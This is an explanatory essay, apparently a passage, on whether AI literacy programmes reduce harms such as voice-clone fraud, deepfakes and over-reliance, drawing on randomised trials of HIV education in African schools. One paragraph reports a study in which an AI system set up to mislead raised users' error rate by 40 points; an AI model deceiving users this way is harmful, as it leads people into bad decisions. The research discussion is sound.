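# Does AI literacy education reduce harm, or only raise knowledge scores?

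## What are AI literacy programmes, and what harm are they meant to prevent?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and question AI systems. Schools, employers, governments and charities teach it in forms ranging from part of the school curriculum to a short video about fake phone calls. Much of this teaching grew out of media literacy, which trains people to read news and advertising critically. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of how countries regulate misinformation, describes media literacy as having broadened to include digital and AI literacy.

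Official definitions of AI literacy vary in their details. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, includes attitudes as well as knowledge and skills. According to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* (2026), a literate pupil understands how AI systems function, evaluates their outputs critically and uses them ethically and creatively. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bases its definition on "skills, knowledge and understanding", as quoted in *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Both definitions describe the learner, and someone could meet either one and still send their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Making people literate therefore does not by itself make them safer.

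A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act gives a slightly narrower legal definition, which also requires the content to resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events.

Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan she could have checked is over-relying on it, but a patient who has no way to check the diagnosis is not. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, collects corporate warnings about over-reliance, one of which also uses a doctor as its example. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts,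 includes emotional dependence on chatbots. Lessons in checking answers can do little about emotional dependence, so the narrower definition is the useful one for judging them.

### What the lessons contain

The OECD and the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched the final version of an AI literacy framework for schools on 18 June 2026. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The framework has four domains (Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI) and sets expectations for pupils at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Some of its activities need no computer, and it includes deciding not to use AI among the things pupils should learn.

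One AI literacy activity, AI for Oceans, comes from CodeAI, the education organisation formerly known as Code.org, and the AILit Framework's *AI in education* page links to it. Pupils label pictures of things floating in the sea as fish or not fish, and the software learns from their labels to sort new pictures. Then the pupils train it on a more subjective label, such as which fish look scary, and see that its answers reflect their own taste. They learn that a model's answers depend on examples that people chose.

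Workplace courses are narrower. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* summarises the Commission's 2025 guidance, under which a firm whose staff use AI to write advertising text or to translate must tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, when a system produces fluent statements with no basis in fact. A lesson might give a copywriter a chatbot's description of a kettle that includes a feature the kettle lacks, and ask them to check every claim against the product sheet. Sidley's *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers* quotes the Commission as saying that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient".

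A deepfake awareness campaign has its audience's attention for minutes rather than school terms, and it usually prepares people for one dangerous situation. A campaign on cloned voices might play a recording of a familiar voice, reveal that a computer produced it, and teach people one rule, which is to hang up when a relative rings begging for money and call back on the number they already have. Some versions also suggest that families agree on a password beforehand.

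These lessons differ greatly in how directly they could prevent harm. The rule about calling back teaches a protective behaviour. The fish-sorting lesson could be excellent, but a pupil would still have to work out a great deal before it stopped anyone from being cheated.

### Four harms, and how far teaching could reach them

The most thorough survey of the harm is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. It documents fraud by cloned voice or face, in which executives have authorised transfers of millions and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones. In one study it cites, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody knows how common such fraud is. Victims and institutions are often too embarrassed to report it, which makes it hard to show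 that a course has reduced it.

Political deception is the harm that politicians mention most readily, but the evidence for it is stronger in the laboratory than outside it. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. Outside the laboratory, they found limited systematic evidence, as of February 2026, that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than human manipulation. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. It would be hard for a literacy programme to show a large reduction in a harm that researchers have struggled to find at scale.

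According to one estimate in the same review, 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Teaching people to spot fakes seems unlikely to help here because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, such content can harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic. If education helps, it has to influence the people who might make or share the images, including the pupils who have used "nudify" apps on their classmates. The EU has since prohibited AI systems that make realistic material of this kind, where that is their purpose or where the provider has left out reasonable safeguards.

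The remaining harm is bad decisions from trusting AI answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment in which 108 people spent half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents, using an AI system set up to cause errors. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. This is an extreme case, since few assistants are set up to mislead. In ordinary use, the danger is more gradual. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* observed that generative AI tools are "nearly accurate", so users lose their suspicion over time and end up trusting them for everything. Months of correct answers therefore make a warning that AI makes mistakes harder to believe, especially as the tools improve.

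### Who presents literacy as protection

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the plainest statement of the harm. Its goals for making society resilient include better AI literacy, which includes being able to avoid manipulation by AI-made propaganda, fraud and fakes. When the school framework came out, Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, made the grander claim that responsible use of AI is essential for Europe's competitiveness and for "protecting our democracy and social cohesion" (The Brussels Times, *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms*, 2026). The aims Rowe gives for the framework itself are more modest: critical thinking, agency, ethical awareness and well-being.

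Other AI literacy initiatives put less emphasis on protecting people from harm. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, has a competency framework for students. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, says the framework is meant to build the competencies that citizens need for national AI strategies and for "inclusive, just and sustainable futures". In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that made promoting AI literacy federal policy, chiefly to prepare a workforce for AI.

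Bengio and colleagues are the most cautious. They list critical media literacy among the measures that could help a society resist AI-made fakes, and they report that OpenAI has committed $50 million to initiatives that include AI literacy and public understanding. But they find "limited evidence" that education or AI literacy could reduce the effect of manipulation, and they cite research in which people who knew about AI, or used it often, were just as likely to be deceived as other people. That research compares people who already differ, so it cannot settle what a course would do, but it does count against the assumption that familiarity with AI protects people.

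The EU has weakened its legal duty on AI literacy. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers of AI systems (those who develop and supply them) and deployers (those who use them in their work) to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy: the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, replaced that text. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff, and the duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level". The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital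 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, days before national authorities could start enforcing the old duty.

The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Goodger had argued the opposite in *AI literacy is not a luxury*, an opinion piece from the European Policy Centre, writing that the need for binding mandates "only grows". But the two versions differ less on preventing harm than the dispute suggests, because even the stricter one required firms to show only that they had taught their staff, not that staff then made fewer mistakes. Internal training records were enough to satisfy the authorities, and the Bundesnetzagentur advised that staff needed no certificate. The Commission's repository of good practice, which held more than 40 initiatives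 by data.europa.eu's count, likewise collected examples of what organisations do.

### From lesson to harm

Every programme of this kind depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. A lesson has to produce knowledge, the knowledge has to change an attitude, the attitude has to become an intention, the intention has to lead to behaviour at the right moment, and the behaviour has to prevent the harm.

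Suppose a retired man goes to a talk about cloned voices at his local library. Three months later, a caller who sounds like his granddaughter tells him in tears that she needs £2,000 by the end of the afternoon. He may have forgotten the talk. He may remember it but believe that criminals only target the rich. He may take the threat seriously but never have made a plan or agreed a password with his family. He may have a plan but stay on the line because the caller begs him not to hang up. Even if he hangs up and rings his granddaughter, he may still pay if she is in a meeting and doesn't answer.

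Two other things can go wrong. The scam may arrive as a text message from his "bank", and he may not think of the talk about voices. Educational researchers call the ability he lacks transfer, which means using what was learned in a lesson in a new situation outside it. He may also hang up on his real granddaughter. This is a false alarm, which means judging a real item to be fake or an honest message to be a scam. Hanging up on everyone would protect him from telephone scams, but it would not give him discernment, the ability to tell true or real items from false or fake ones, with errors in both directions counted.

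Good teaching may have little effect at the end of the chain because people can drop out at each link. If four in five people get past each of the five links, about a third (0.8⁵) reach the end. This figure is only an illustration, since real links differ in strength and someone who gets past one is probably more likely to get past the next. People can also be protected without going through the chain. For example, a company that requires a call-back before any large transfer can protect an employee who has never heard of voice cloning.

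### How to tell whether a programme works

People who sign up for a course on scams were probably careful already, so comparing them with everyone else shows little about whether the course works. In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the programme, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the programme. *Determinants and consequences of AI literacy* (Falk and Kosse, 2026) uses a randomised trial of mentoring to test whether it affected children's AI skills years later. In 2011 a computer picked 212 of 590 children in Cologne and Bonn whose families would be offered a mentor, and the other 378 served as the comparison group.

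Assigning individual children at random works well for mentoring but badly for lessons. A teacher addresses a whole class, and pupils talk in the corridor, so the comparison group soon hears what the others learned. A cluster-randomised trial therefore assigns whole schools or communities at random. This requires more pupils, because pupils at the same school resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. To calculate the effective sample size, statisticians divide the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ measures how alike schoolmates are. With 50 pupils per school and a ρ of only 0.02, a trial of 5,000 pupils provides about as much information as one with 2,500 independent pupils.

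Drawing lots makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't correct a poor measure. The easiest measure to collect is a knowledge score, which comes from a test usually given soon after the teaching. The next easiest is reported behaviour, which is what people say they do in a survey or interview. Falk and Kosse also rely on self-report, using four questions on which participants rate their own competence with AI. Measured behaviour is what researchers observe or record directly. To find out whether office staff check a chatbot's work, an evaluator can ask them, or can plant ten errors in a draft and count how many remain after they review it. The two methods may well give different results, and a course can widen the gap, because staff who have just learned that they should check also know that they are expected to say they do.

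The harm outcome comes after behaviour and is the damage a programme is meant to prevent, such as stolen money, a wrong decision or an infection. Researchers who tested HIV education in African schools had the same trouble with questionnaires, and some went on to measure a biological outcome, a harm that a medical test can detect regardless of what the pupil reports.

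## Did HIV education in African schools reduce infection?

Trials in Tanzania, Zimbabwe and South Africa found no reduction in HIV or genital herpes from HIV education in schools. But young people in the programme communities in Tanzania and Zimbabwe had learned from the teaching, and still knew more than others years later.

The researchers tested for HIV and herpes simplex virus type 2 (HSV-2), the usual cause of genital herpes. Health officials most want to prevent HIV, but few teenagers carry it, even in badly affected regions, so chance strongly affects the count. HSV-2 is much more common. It spreads through sex and stays in the body for life, so antibodies in the blood reveal past exposure.

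### MEMA kwa Vijana in Tanzania

MEMA kwa Vijana ("good things for young people"), an adolescent sexual health programme, started in 1999 in rural parts of Tanzania's Mwanza Region. Researchers sorted 20 communities into three bands of risk and drew lots to choose ten that would receive the programme and ten that would not (Doyle, Ross and colleagues, 2010, *Long-Term Biological and Behavioural Impact of an Adolescent Sexual Health Intervention*). They accepted only draws in which the two groups had similar levels of HIV and chlamydia at the start.

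Teachers, helped by pupils, gave about a dozen 40-minute lessons a year in the last three years of primary school, roughly 24 hours in all. The first year covered the facts about AIDS, common misconceptions about sex and how to refuse it. By the third, pupils were practising saying no and learning how to use a condom correctly. Outside school, health workers learned to make their clinics friendlier to young patients, and each community held a youth health week every year. Young people began distributing condoms in early 2000, after an evaluation found that their age group had trouble getting them. Government employees did nearly all of this work, and eight staff from the African Medical and Research Foundation trained and supported them.

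Ross, Changalucha and colleagues (2007), in *Biological and behavioural impact of an adolescent sexual health intervention in Tanzania*, recruited 9,645 adolescents in late 1998. The first survey, about three years later, reached 73% of them. The knowledge scores came from very short tests. To pass the one on preventing pregnancy, a young person had to say correctly whether a girl can conceive the first time she has sex, whether a condom can prevent pregnancy and whether abstinence can. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In the programme communities 84% of young men got all three right, against 50% elsewhere. A separate group of pupils took a school examination in 2002, and their results confirmed that the programme had raised knowledge.

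Young men also reported safer behaviour. In the programme communities, 19% reported having more than one partner in the past year, against 28% in the comparison communities. Young men in the programme communities were also more likely to say they had used a condom the last time they had sex. Young women's answers to both questions differed little between the two groups.

The blood tests were less encouraging. HSV-2 was about equally common in both groups. Only five boys in the trial caught HIV, too few to compare the groups. Among girls, there were 16 new HIV infections in the programme communities and 24 in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

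There were good reasons to think three years was too short. Girls in the area tend to have older partners, so safer behaviour among schoolboys would take years to protect the girls they later slept with. Also, 40% of the young people surveyed had received only one year of lessons, and the oldest pupils, who were most at risk, had received the least teaching. Doyle and colleagues therefore went back in 2007 and 2008, almost nine years after the programme began, when nine successive year groups had gone through it.

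They interviewed and tested 13,814 people, with a median age of 22 for men and 21 for women. Two-thirds had been at school for three years of the lessons, or for the equivalent years in the comparison communities. They had taken their last lesson an average of 5.4 years earlier. The table compares selected results from the two surveys. Each cell gives the figure for the programme communities, the figure for the comparison communities, and the adjusted ratio between them with its 95% interval.

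| Outcome | Men, 2001/2 | Men, 2007/8 | Women, 2001/2 | Women, 2007/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how HIV spreads | 65% v 45%; 1.44 (1.25–1.67) | 73% v 66%; 1.11 (0.99–1.23) | 58% v 40%; 1.41 (1.14–1.75) | 68% v 61%; 1.11 (1.00–1.24) |
| Knows how to prevent pregnancy | 84% v 50%; 1.66 (1.55–1.78) | 83% v 69%; 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 72% v 46%; 1.58 (1.26–1.99) | 71% v 60%; 1.17 (1.06–1.30) |
| Says a girl may refuse sex (three questions) | 22% v 12%; 1.77 (1.42–2.22) | 28% v 22%; 1.31 (0.97–1.77) | 27% v 19%; 1.42 (1.11–1.81) | 11% v 10%; 1.09 (0.67–1.77) |
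| Reports more than one partner in past year | 19% v 28%; 0.69 (0.49–0.95) | 41% v 45%; 0.92 (0.79–1.08) | 9% v 8%; 1.04 (0.58–1.89) | 10% v 10%; 0.97 (0.76–1.23) |
| Reports condom use at last sex* | 29% v 20%; 1.47 (1.12–1.93) | 34% v 29%; 1.19 (0.91–1.54) | 27% v 22%; 1.12 (0.85–1.48) | 19% v 15%; 1.27 (0.97–1.67) |
| Has HSV-2 | 11.3% v 12.5%; 0.92 (0.69–1.22) | 25.0% v 26.7%; 0.94 (0.77–1.15) | 21.3% v 20.8%; 1.05 (0.83–1.32) | 40.3% v 42.5%; 0.96 (0.87–1.06) |
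| HIV† | too few cases | 2.0% v 1.7%; 0.91 (0.50–1.65) | 3.2 v 4.7; 0.75 (0.34–1.66) | 3.9% v 4.2%; 1.07 (0.68–1.67) |

*In 2007/8, this was measured only among people who had had sex in the past year.
†For women in 2001/2, this is the number of new infections per 1,000 people per year; in 2007/8, it is the share of people with HIV.

Knowledge lasted well. The gap between the two groups of young men in knowledge of how to prevent pregnancy shrank from 34 percentage points to 14, but almost entirely because the comparison group caught up. Doyle and colleagues suggest that this group had learned from national media campaigns, antenatal clinics and personal experience of pregnancy. The two surveys covered mostly different people at different ages, so the change in the gap is only a rough guide to how fast the effect of a lesson fades.

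Attitudes changed much less. Three questions on attitudes asked whether a girl can refuse sex with an older man, whether she can refuse her boyfriend, and whether accepting a gift obliges her to agree to sex. In the second survey, only 11% of women in the programme communities gave the desired answer to all three, about the same as in the other communities.

The second survey found two clear differences in behaviour. Among men, 37% in the programme communities reported more than four lifetime partners, compared with 44% elsewhere. Among women who had recently had sex with a casual partner, 45% in the programme communities said they had used a condom the last time, compared with 31% elsewhere. Most other answers about behaviour also favoured the programme communities, but by amounts that chance could explain.

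HSV-2 prevalence was 40.3% among women in the programme communities and 42.5% among women in the others. Rates of syphilis, chlamydia, gonorrhoea and unplanned pregnancy did not differ significantly either.

### What the ratios can rule out

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.75 means that an outcome was a quarter less common in the programme communities. The ratios were adjusted because the two groups were not identical. The analysts first used a statistical model to predict the number of cases in each community from the age and ethnic group of the people surveyed and the community's risk band. The model did not include whether a community had received the programme. They then divided the actual number of cases in each community by the predicted number, took the geometric mean of the ten results in each group, and divided the programme group's mean by the comparison group's.

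This procedure gives every community the same weight, however many people attended the survey there, so it can reverse the direction of a small difference. Among men in 2007/8, HIV was slightly more common in the programme communities (2.0% against 1.7%), but the adjusted ratio of 0.91 suggests it was slightly less common. Since two reasonable methods give opposite directions, the sensible conclusion is that the trial detected no effect.

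The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. It is wider than a survey of 13,814 people might suggest because the lottery assigned communities, not individuals, so the analysis compares 20 community results. For HSV-2 in women, the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.06, so the programme could have prevented up to 13% of infections or caused up to 6% more. It is very unlikely to have prevented a quarter of them, the effect the researchers designed the survey to detect.

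The trial's evidence on HIV is much less conclusive. The interval for women runs from 0.68 to 1.67, so the data fit both a programme that prevented a third of infections and one that increased them by two thirds. Before the survey, Doyle and colleagues calculated that they would have a good chance of detecting a halving of HIV among men or a 35% reduction among women. The trial could easily have missed a one-in-five reduction in HIV infections, which would be well worth the programme's cost.

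The herpes result makes even that smaller benefit doubtful. Both viruses spread through sex, so lessons that reduced risky sex enough to affect HIV should also have affected herpes, which is more common. This inference isn't conclusive, because condoms protect less well against herpes than against HIV, but it is the best available from a trial of this size.

The survey also missed some of the people most at risk. It left out anyone who had dropped out of school before year 5, and it probably missed many of the fishermen, miners and traders who move around for work. The researchers surveyed about half of the estimated 720 eligible men and 720 eligible women from each community. People who were hard to find may have responded to the lessons differently, although it is hard to see why they would have benefited more.

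If the lessons protected people, those who received more of them should have had fewer infections. To check this, Doyle, Weiss and colleagues (2011), in *The Long-Term Impact of the MEMA kwa Vijana*, counted the years of teaching each person could have received before 2003, when supervision became weaker. More years of teaching improved knowledge and reported attitudes but made no visible difference to herpes (HSV-2). For one, two and three years of teaching, the ratios were 1.13, 1.20 and 1.23 for knowing how to prevent pregnancy, 1.11, 1.21 and 1.41 for attitudes, and 0.98, 0.94 and 0.98 for HSV-2.

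The results for reported symptoms were closer to the questionnaire results than to the laboratory results. In the second survey, 5% of men in the programme communities reported a genital ulcer in the past year, against 7% elsewhere, a ratio of 0.76 (0.59–0.99). The gap among women was similar. Herpes and syphilis both cause genital ulcers, yet the tests found no clear difference in either. Some of the gap in reported ulcers may be real, but an evaluation that relied on reported symptoms would have shown a health benefit that the blood tests did not support.

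Poor preparation or delivery is unlikely to explain these results. The programme's designers spent two years developing and piloting it, and outside experts judged that schools and clinics carried it out well between 1999 and 2002, according to the evaluation *The need to promote behaviour change at the cultural level*. The evaluation attributes part of the programme's limited effect to local culture.

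### Regai Dzive Shiri in Zimbabwe

A trial in rural Zimbabwe went further in trying to change the community around the pupils. *The Regai Dzive Shiri project* (Cowan, Pascoe and colleagues, 2010) randomly assigned 30 communities in 2003 to start the programme immediately or wait until 2007. Trained school leavers taught young people in and out of school. Parents and other local adults could attend a 22-session course on reproductive health and talking to teenagers, and nurses learned how to make rural clinics more accessible to young people.

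Zimbabwe's economic collapse then disrupted the study. The researchers had planned to follow 6,791 pupils for four years, but a check in 2006 found that about 46% were no longer there, mostly because they had moved away. Those who stayed were at lower risk of HIV than those who left. In 2007 the team instead surveyed 4,684 people aged 18 to 22 then living in the communities, whether or not they had been there when the programme began. Just over 40% had attended at least ten sessions.

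Knowledge also improved in this trial, which reported odds ratios. These compare the odds of an outcome (the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't) in the two groups. The odds of knowing about sexually transmitted diseases were 1.59 times as high for men in the programme communities and 1.45 times as high for women. The trial found no reduction in HIV or HSV-2. The odds ratio for HIV was 1.20 (0.66–2.18) in men and 1.15 (0.81–1.64) in women, and for HSV-2 it was 1.23 (0.69–2.18) in men and 1.24 (0.93–1.65) in women. All four estimates are slightly above 1, the direction of harm, but the intervals are too wide to show that the programme caused any.

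The results for pregnancy are harder to interpret. Women in the programme communities were less likely to say they had ever been pregnant (odds ratio 0.64, 0.49–0.83), but urine tests found almost as many current pregnancies there as elsewhere (0.92, 0.70–1.19). Both results could be accurate, because a urine test detects only a current pregnancy, while the question covers a woman's whole life. Or women who had heard a great deal about avoiding pregnancy may have been less willing to admit to one.

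Many people had attended few sessions or none, so the trial might have failed because they received too little teaching. Yu, Hein and Bagenda (2018), in *Preventing HIV and HSV-2 through improving knowledge and attitudes*, obtained the original data to investigate this, and reproduced the published results with only minor discrepancies. They then compared people by how much of the programme they had received. Those with more exposure had improved more in knowledge and attitudes, and women with more exposure were less likely to report not using a condom the last time they had sex.

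Yu and colleagues then found that people with better knowledge and attitudes had similar odds of having HIV or HSV-2 to people who knew less, a relationship the original analysis had not examined. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly chosen communities, since people differ in many ways besides what they know, and someone who has tested positive may have learned about HIV at the clinic. Still, it counts against the idea that the programme would have worked if more people had learned its lessons.

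### Scripted lessons in South Africa

South Africa taught about HIV in a school subject called life orientation, but lessons varied between schools, so the education department wrote scripted lesson plans. In *Impact evaluation of scripted lesson plans for HIV-related content*, Speizer, Mandal and colleagues (2020) tested the plans in Mpumalanga and KwaZulu-Natal, two provinces with high rates of infection. They randomly assigned 58 schools to use the scripts, with four or five days of teacher training, and 57 to continue with the usual curriculum. They followed girls for two years from grade 8, when the girls were about 13 and a half, and tested dried blood spots for HSV-2 and HIV.

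The scripts did not raise knowledge, the first step toward reducing infection. In KwaZulu-Natal, the share of knowledge questions that girls answered correctly rose from 29% to 39% in the scripted schools and from 28% to 38% in the other schools. Across the two provinces, the estimated effect on knowledge was 0.00.

The girls in the scripted schools had gained no extra knowledge, so they were unlikely to avoid more infections. Among the 2,802 girls found again, the rate of new HSV-2 infections in the scripted schools was 0.84 times the rate elsewhere. The standard error implies an interval of about 0.55 to 1.29, which is consistent with a sizeable benefit or some harm. HIV infection did not differ significantly between the groups. Girls in the scripted schools were more likely to have had a recent HIV test, which the lessons encouraged.

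They also reported pregnancies at 1.55 times the rate in the other schools. The p-value was 0.038, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 26 if the scripts had no effect. Speizer and colleagues examined more than a dozen outcomes, so one such result is not surprising, and the increase may well be due to chance.

This trial provides only limited evidence about HIV education in general. The comparison schools covered the same topics, so it compared scripted lessons with ordinary ones, not with no lessons at all. Many pupils also never received the full programme, because the department was late in approving the grade 10 material. The Tanzanian failure was very different, because teachers there taught the lessons and pupils learned them, but infections did not change.

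### The trials taken together

Pooling several trials narrows the confidence intervals. *School-based interventions for preventing HIV, sexually transmitted infections, and pregnancy in adolescents* (Mason-Jones, Sinclair and colleagues, 2016) did this for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review accepted only randomised trials with an objective measure of infection or pregnancy, and found eight, with 55,157 adolescents. Five of the trials were in Africa, two in Britain and one in Chile.

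Only three trials of lessons, in Tanzania, Zimbabwe and Kenya, supplied results for HIV and HSV-2. Across them, the risk of HIV with lessons was 1.03 times the risk without (0.80–1.32), and the risk of HSV-2 was 1.04 times as high (0.94–1.15). The risk of being pregnant at the end of the trial was 0.99 times as high with lessons as without (0.85–1.16).

Mason-Jones and colleagues have moderate confidence in the results for HSV-2 and pregnancy, where the confidence intervals probably exclude any effect large enough to matter. They have low confidence in the result for HIV. They calculate that a trial would need 43,576 participants to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction in HIV where 1% of adolescents have it. A trial would need 3,606 to detect the same reduction in HSV-2 where 11% have it. Trials that assign whole schools need still more participants, for the reasons given in the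 previous section.

In the pooled results, almost all of the lessons' apparent 45% reduction in pregnancies over longer periods came from the trial in Chile, which was badly flawed. Without that trial, the reduction was 7%, with a confidence interval that included no effect (0.81–1.08). The Chilean trial assigned classes alternately rather than at random, and one of its comparison groups had already had six pregnancies at the start, while the taught group had had none. It also counted pregnancies from school records in a country where abortion was illegal and many pregnancies would have stayed hidden.

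The same review includes evidence that blood tests can detect a benefit in a trial of ordinary size. In Malawi, researchers gave schoolgirls and their families monthly cash. Eighteen months later, 5 of the 488 girls who received it had HSV-2, compared with 27 of the 796 who did not. The numbers are small and nobody tested the girls at the start, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. A trial in Kenya also found less HSV-2 among pupils who received both free school uniforms and lessons, but not among those who received only one of the two.

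Sani, Abraham and colleagues (2016), in *School-based sexual health education interventions to prevent STI/HIV in sub-Saharan Africa*, cast a wider net. They accepted studies without random assignment and studies that only asked pupils about condoms, and so gathered 31 programmes with about 70,000 participants. No evaluation found a significant effect on HIV or HSV-2. Reported condom use did rise, by an amount that depended on how and when researchers measured it:

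| Type of study | Time since programme | Odds ratio for reported condom use |
|---|---|---|
| Not randomised | Under 6 months | 2.88 (1.41–5.90) |
| Randomised | Under 6 months | 1.62 (1.03–2.55) |
| Randomised | 6 to 10 months | 1.40 (1.16–1.68) |
| Randomised | Over 10 months | 1.22 (0.99–1.50) |

The non-randomised studies, which have the weaker design, found a larger effect than the randomised trials. Among the randomised trials, the effect was smaller when researchers measured it later. Each row of the table draws on different trials, so it does not track the same pupils over time. But someone who read only the short-term, non-randomised studies would conclude that lessons nearly tripled the odds of using a condom.

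In six trials with 18,795 participants, Mason-Jones and colleagues found that pupils who had been taught were no more likely than others to report using a condom the last time they had sex (ratio 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.03). Their review had stricter rules for including trials, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Sani and colleagues, since trials that collect blood or trace pregnancies tend to be large and to run for years. In the wider review, the median follow-up was eight months for condom use and 54 months for infections, so the encouraging reports of condom use mostly came from an earlier period of the pupils' lives than the discouraging blood tests.

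Poor teaching could explain some of the disappointing results in that wider group. Reports on only 12 of the 31 programmes described how teachers carried them out, and only seven of those recorded whether the teachers kept to the plan. The Tanzanian trial remains the most informative because its researchers checked the teaching and also measured infections.

More recent research gives little reason to revise these estimates. *Systematic review of cash plus or bundled interventions targeting adolescents in Africa* (2024) covers programmes that combine money with training or other services. Ten of its studies measured knowledge of HIV prevention, and nine found an improvement, although in one of those the gain had disappeared by the final survey. These programmes are broader than school lessons, but the results confirm that teaching reliably raises knowledge.

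*Condom use increased after a peer group intervention implemented by community volunteers* (2024) studied community peer groups in Malawi. Condom use rose, but people who knew more about HIV were no more likely to use condoms once the analysis took other factors into account. An earlier Malawian study and a South African survey found the same, although surveys from five other African countries found that better-informed people used condoms more.

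## Why did better knowledge not lower infection?

Pupils in the Tanzanian programme learned how to avoid HIV, and many still knew years later, but herpes was about as common among them as among young people who had not had the lessons. Researchers have offered seven main explanations. Some imply that the lessons worked but the trial failed to detect the benefit. The others involve problems with the lessons, with young people's survey answers, or with their lives outside the classroom.

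### Too small or too short

After the first survey found no effect on infection, MEMA kwa Vijana (2008) set out the trial team's possible explanations in a briefing paper. The programme might have changed only what young people knew and said, or it might have needed extra components or more time. The argument about time was reasonable, since only 26% of those surveyed had been at school for all three years of the lessons.

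If this argument were right, a later and larger survey should have found a benefit. By 2007/8, two-thirds had been at school for all three years, and many of the girls' older partners could have had the lessons too. Blood tests found 395 people with HIV and 4,558 with herpes, but neither infection was clearly less common in the programme communities. Doyle and colleagues conclude that this tends to contradict the common belief that better knowledge, attitudes and reported behaviour will eventually reduce infections. The survey could still have missed a modest effect on HIV, but a shortage of time or cases cannot explain the herpes result.

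### A comparison group that learned too

Young people in the comparison communities knew more about HIV by the second survey, perhaps because of media campaigns and clinics. If people in both groups had learned enough to protect themselves, infections would have fallen in both, and the trial would have found no difference.

The surveys cannot show whether infections fell over time, because the median age of respondents rose from 15 in 1998 to 22 in 2007/8, and older people have had more chances to catch an infection. But the timing doesn't fit the explanation that the comparison communities were also learning about sexual health. Herpes was about equally common in both groups even in 2001/2, when the gap in knowledge was widest and the comparison communities had very little sexual health teaching of their own. The programme's lessons reached the comparison schools between 2005 and 2007, but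 by then everyone in the later survey had left primary school.

*Adolescent girls and young women* (Dellar, Dlamini and Abdool Karim, 2015) raises the related possibility that being at school may itself protect young people so well that lessons about HIV can add little. This might explain a lack of effect among current pupils, but it is less convincing for the 2007/8 survey, whose participants had finished primary school at least three years earlier. About two in five of the women had herpes, so there was still a lot of infection to prevent.

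### Poor delivery

Poor delivery may well explain why the scripted lessons in South Africa achieved so little, but it cannot explain the Tanzanian result. Checks of pupils' exercise books showed that teachers had given more than 80% of the lessons by October of each year from 1999 to 2001. In the 2002 school examination, 84% of pupils in the programme communities passed, compared with 50% elsewhere, and 26% scored at least 80%, compared with fewer than 1%. Pupils would be very unlikely to do so well if their teachers had skipped the lessons.

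*A process evaluation of a school-based adolescent sexual health intervention* (Plummer, Wight and colleagues, 2007) found that most teachers taught the material well but sometimes had difficulty with the new teaching styles. The programme also trained pupils as peer educators, who performed its scripted dramas well but were less successful as advisers and role models.

Some schools had much worse problems. Researchers who spent long periods in nine villages describe poor attendance, beatings, unpaid work by pupils and sexual abuse by some teachers (Plummer, Wight and colleagues, 2007, *Are schools a good setting for adolescent sexual health promotion*). A girl is unlikely to learn much from a lesson on refusing older men if the teacher giving it is pressing her for sex.

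In *Where to for Sexual Health Education for Adolescents in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, a commentary published with the trial's long-term results, Jewkes (2010) argues that the school setting was the biggest threat to programmes of this kind. She also thinks the pupils had too little teaching. Even those who attended everything had only 24 hours, and she estimates that many had fewer than eight. She compares this with the 50 hours of Stepping Stones, a programme she adapted for South Africa. In her view, the Tanzanian result shows that schools must learn to teach the subject better, not that school programmes cannot work.

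Doyle, Weiss and colleagues (2011) analysed the results by years of teaching and found that the ratio for herpes was no better after three years of lessons than after one. This is some evidence against the argument about hours, but nobody in the trial received close to 50 hours, so a much longer course might have done better.

### An abstinence-only message

Tanzania's education department banned promoting or demonstrating condoms in schools and insisted on teaching abstinence, a strategy that, in Jewkes's view, research has shown to be ineffective. The ban did some damage, as many pupils, and even some peer educators, had only a vague idea of how to use a condom, according to *The need to promote behaviour change at the cultural level*.

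But the programme as a whole taught more than abstinence. The final year of lessons covered condoms, and most classes visited a clinic where staff demonstrated them and told pupils they could have them free. Young volunteers also sold condoms in the villages.

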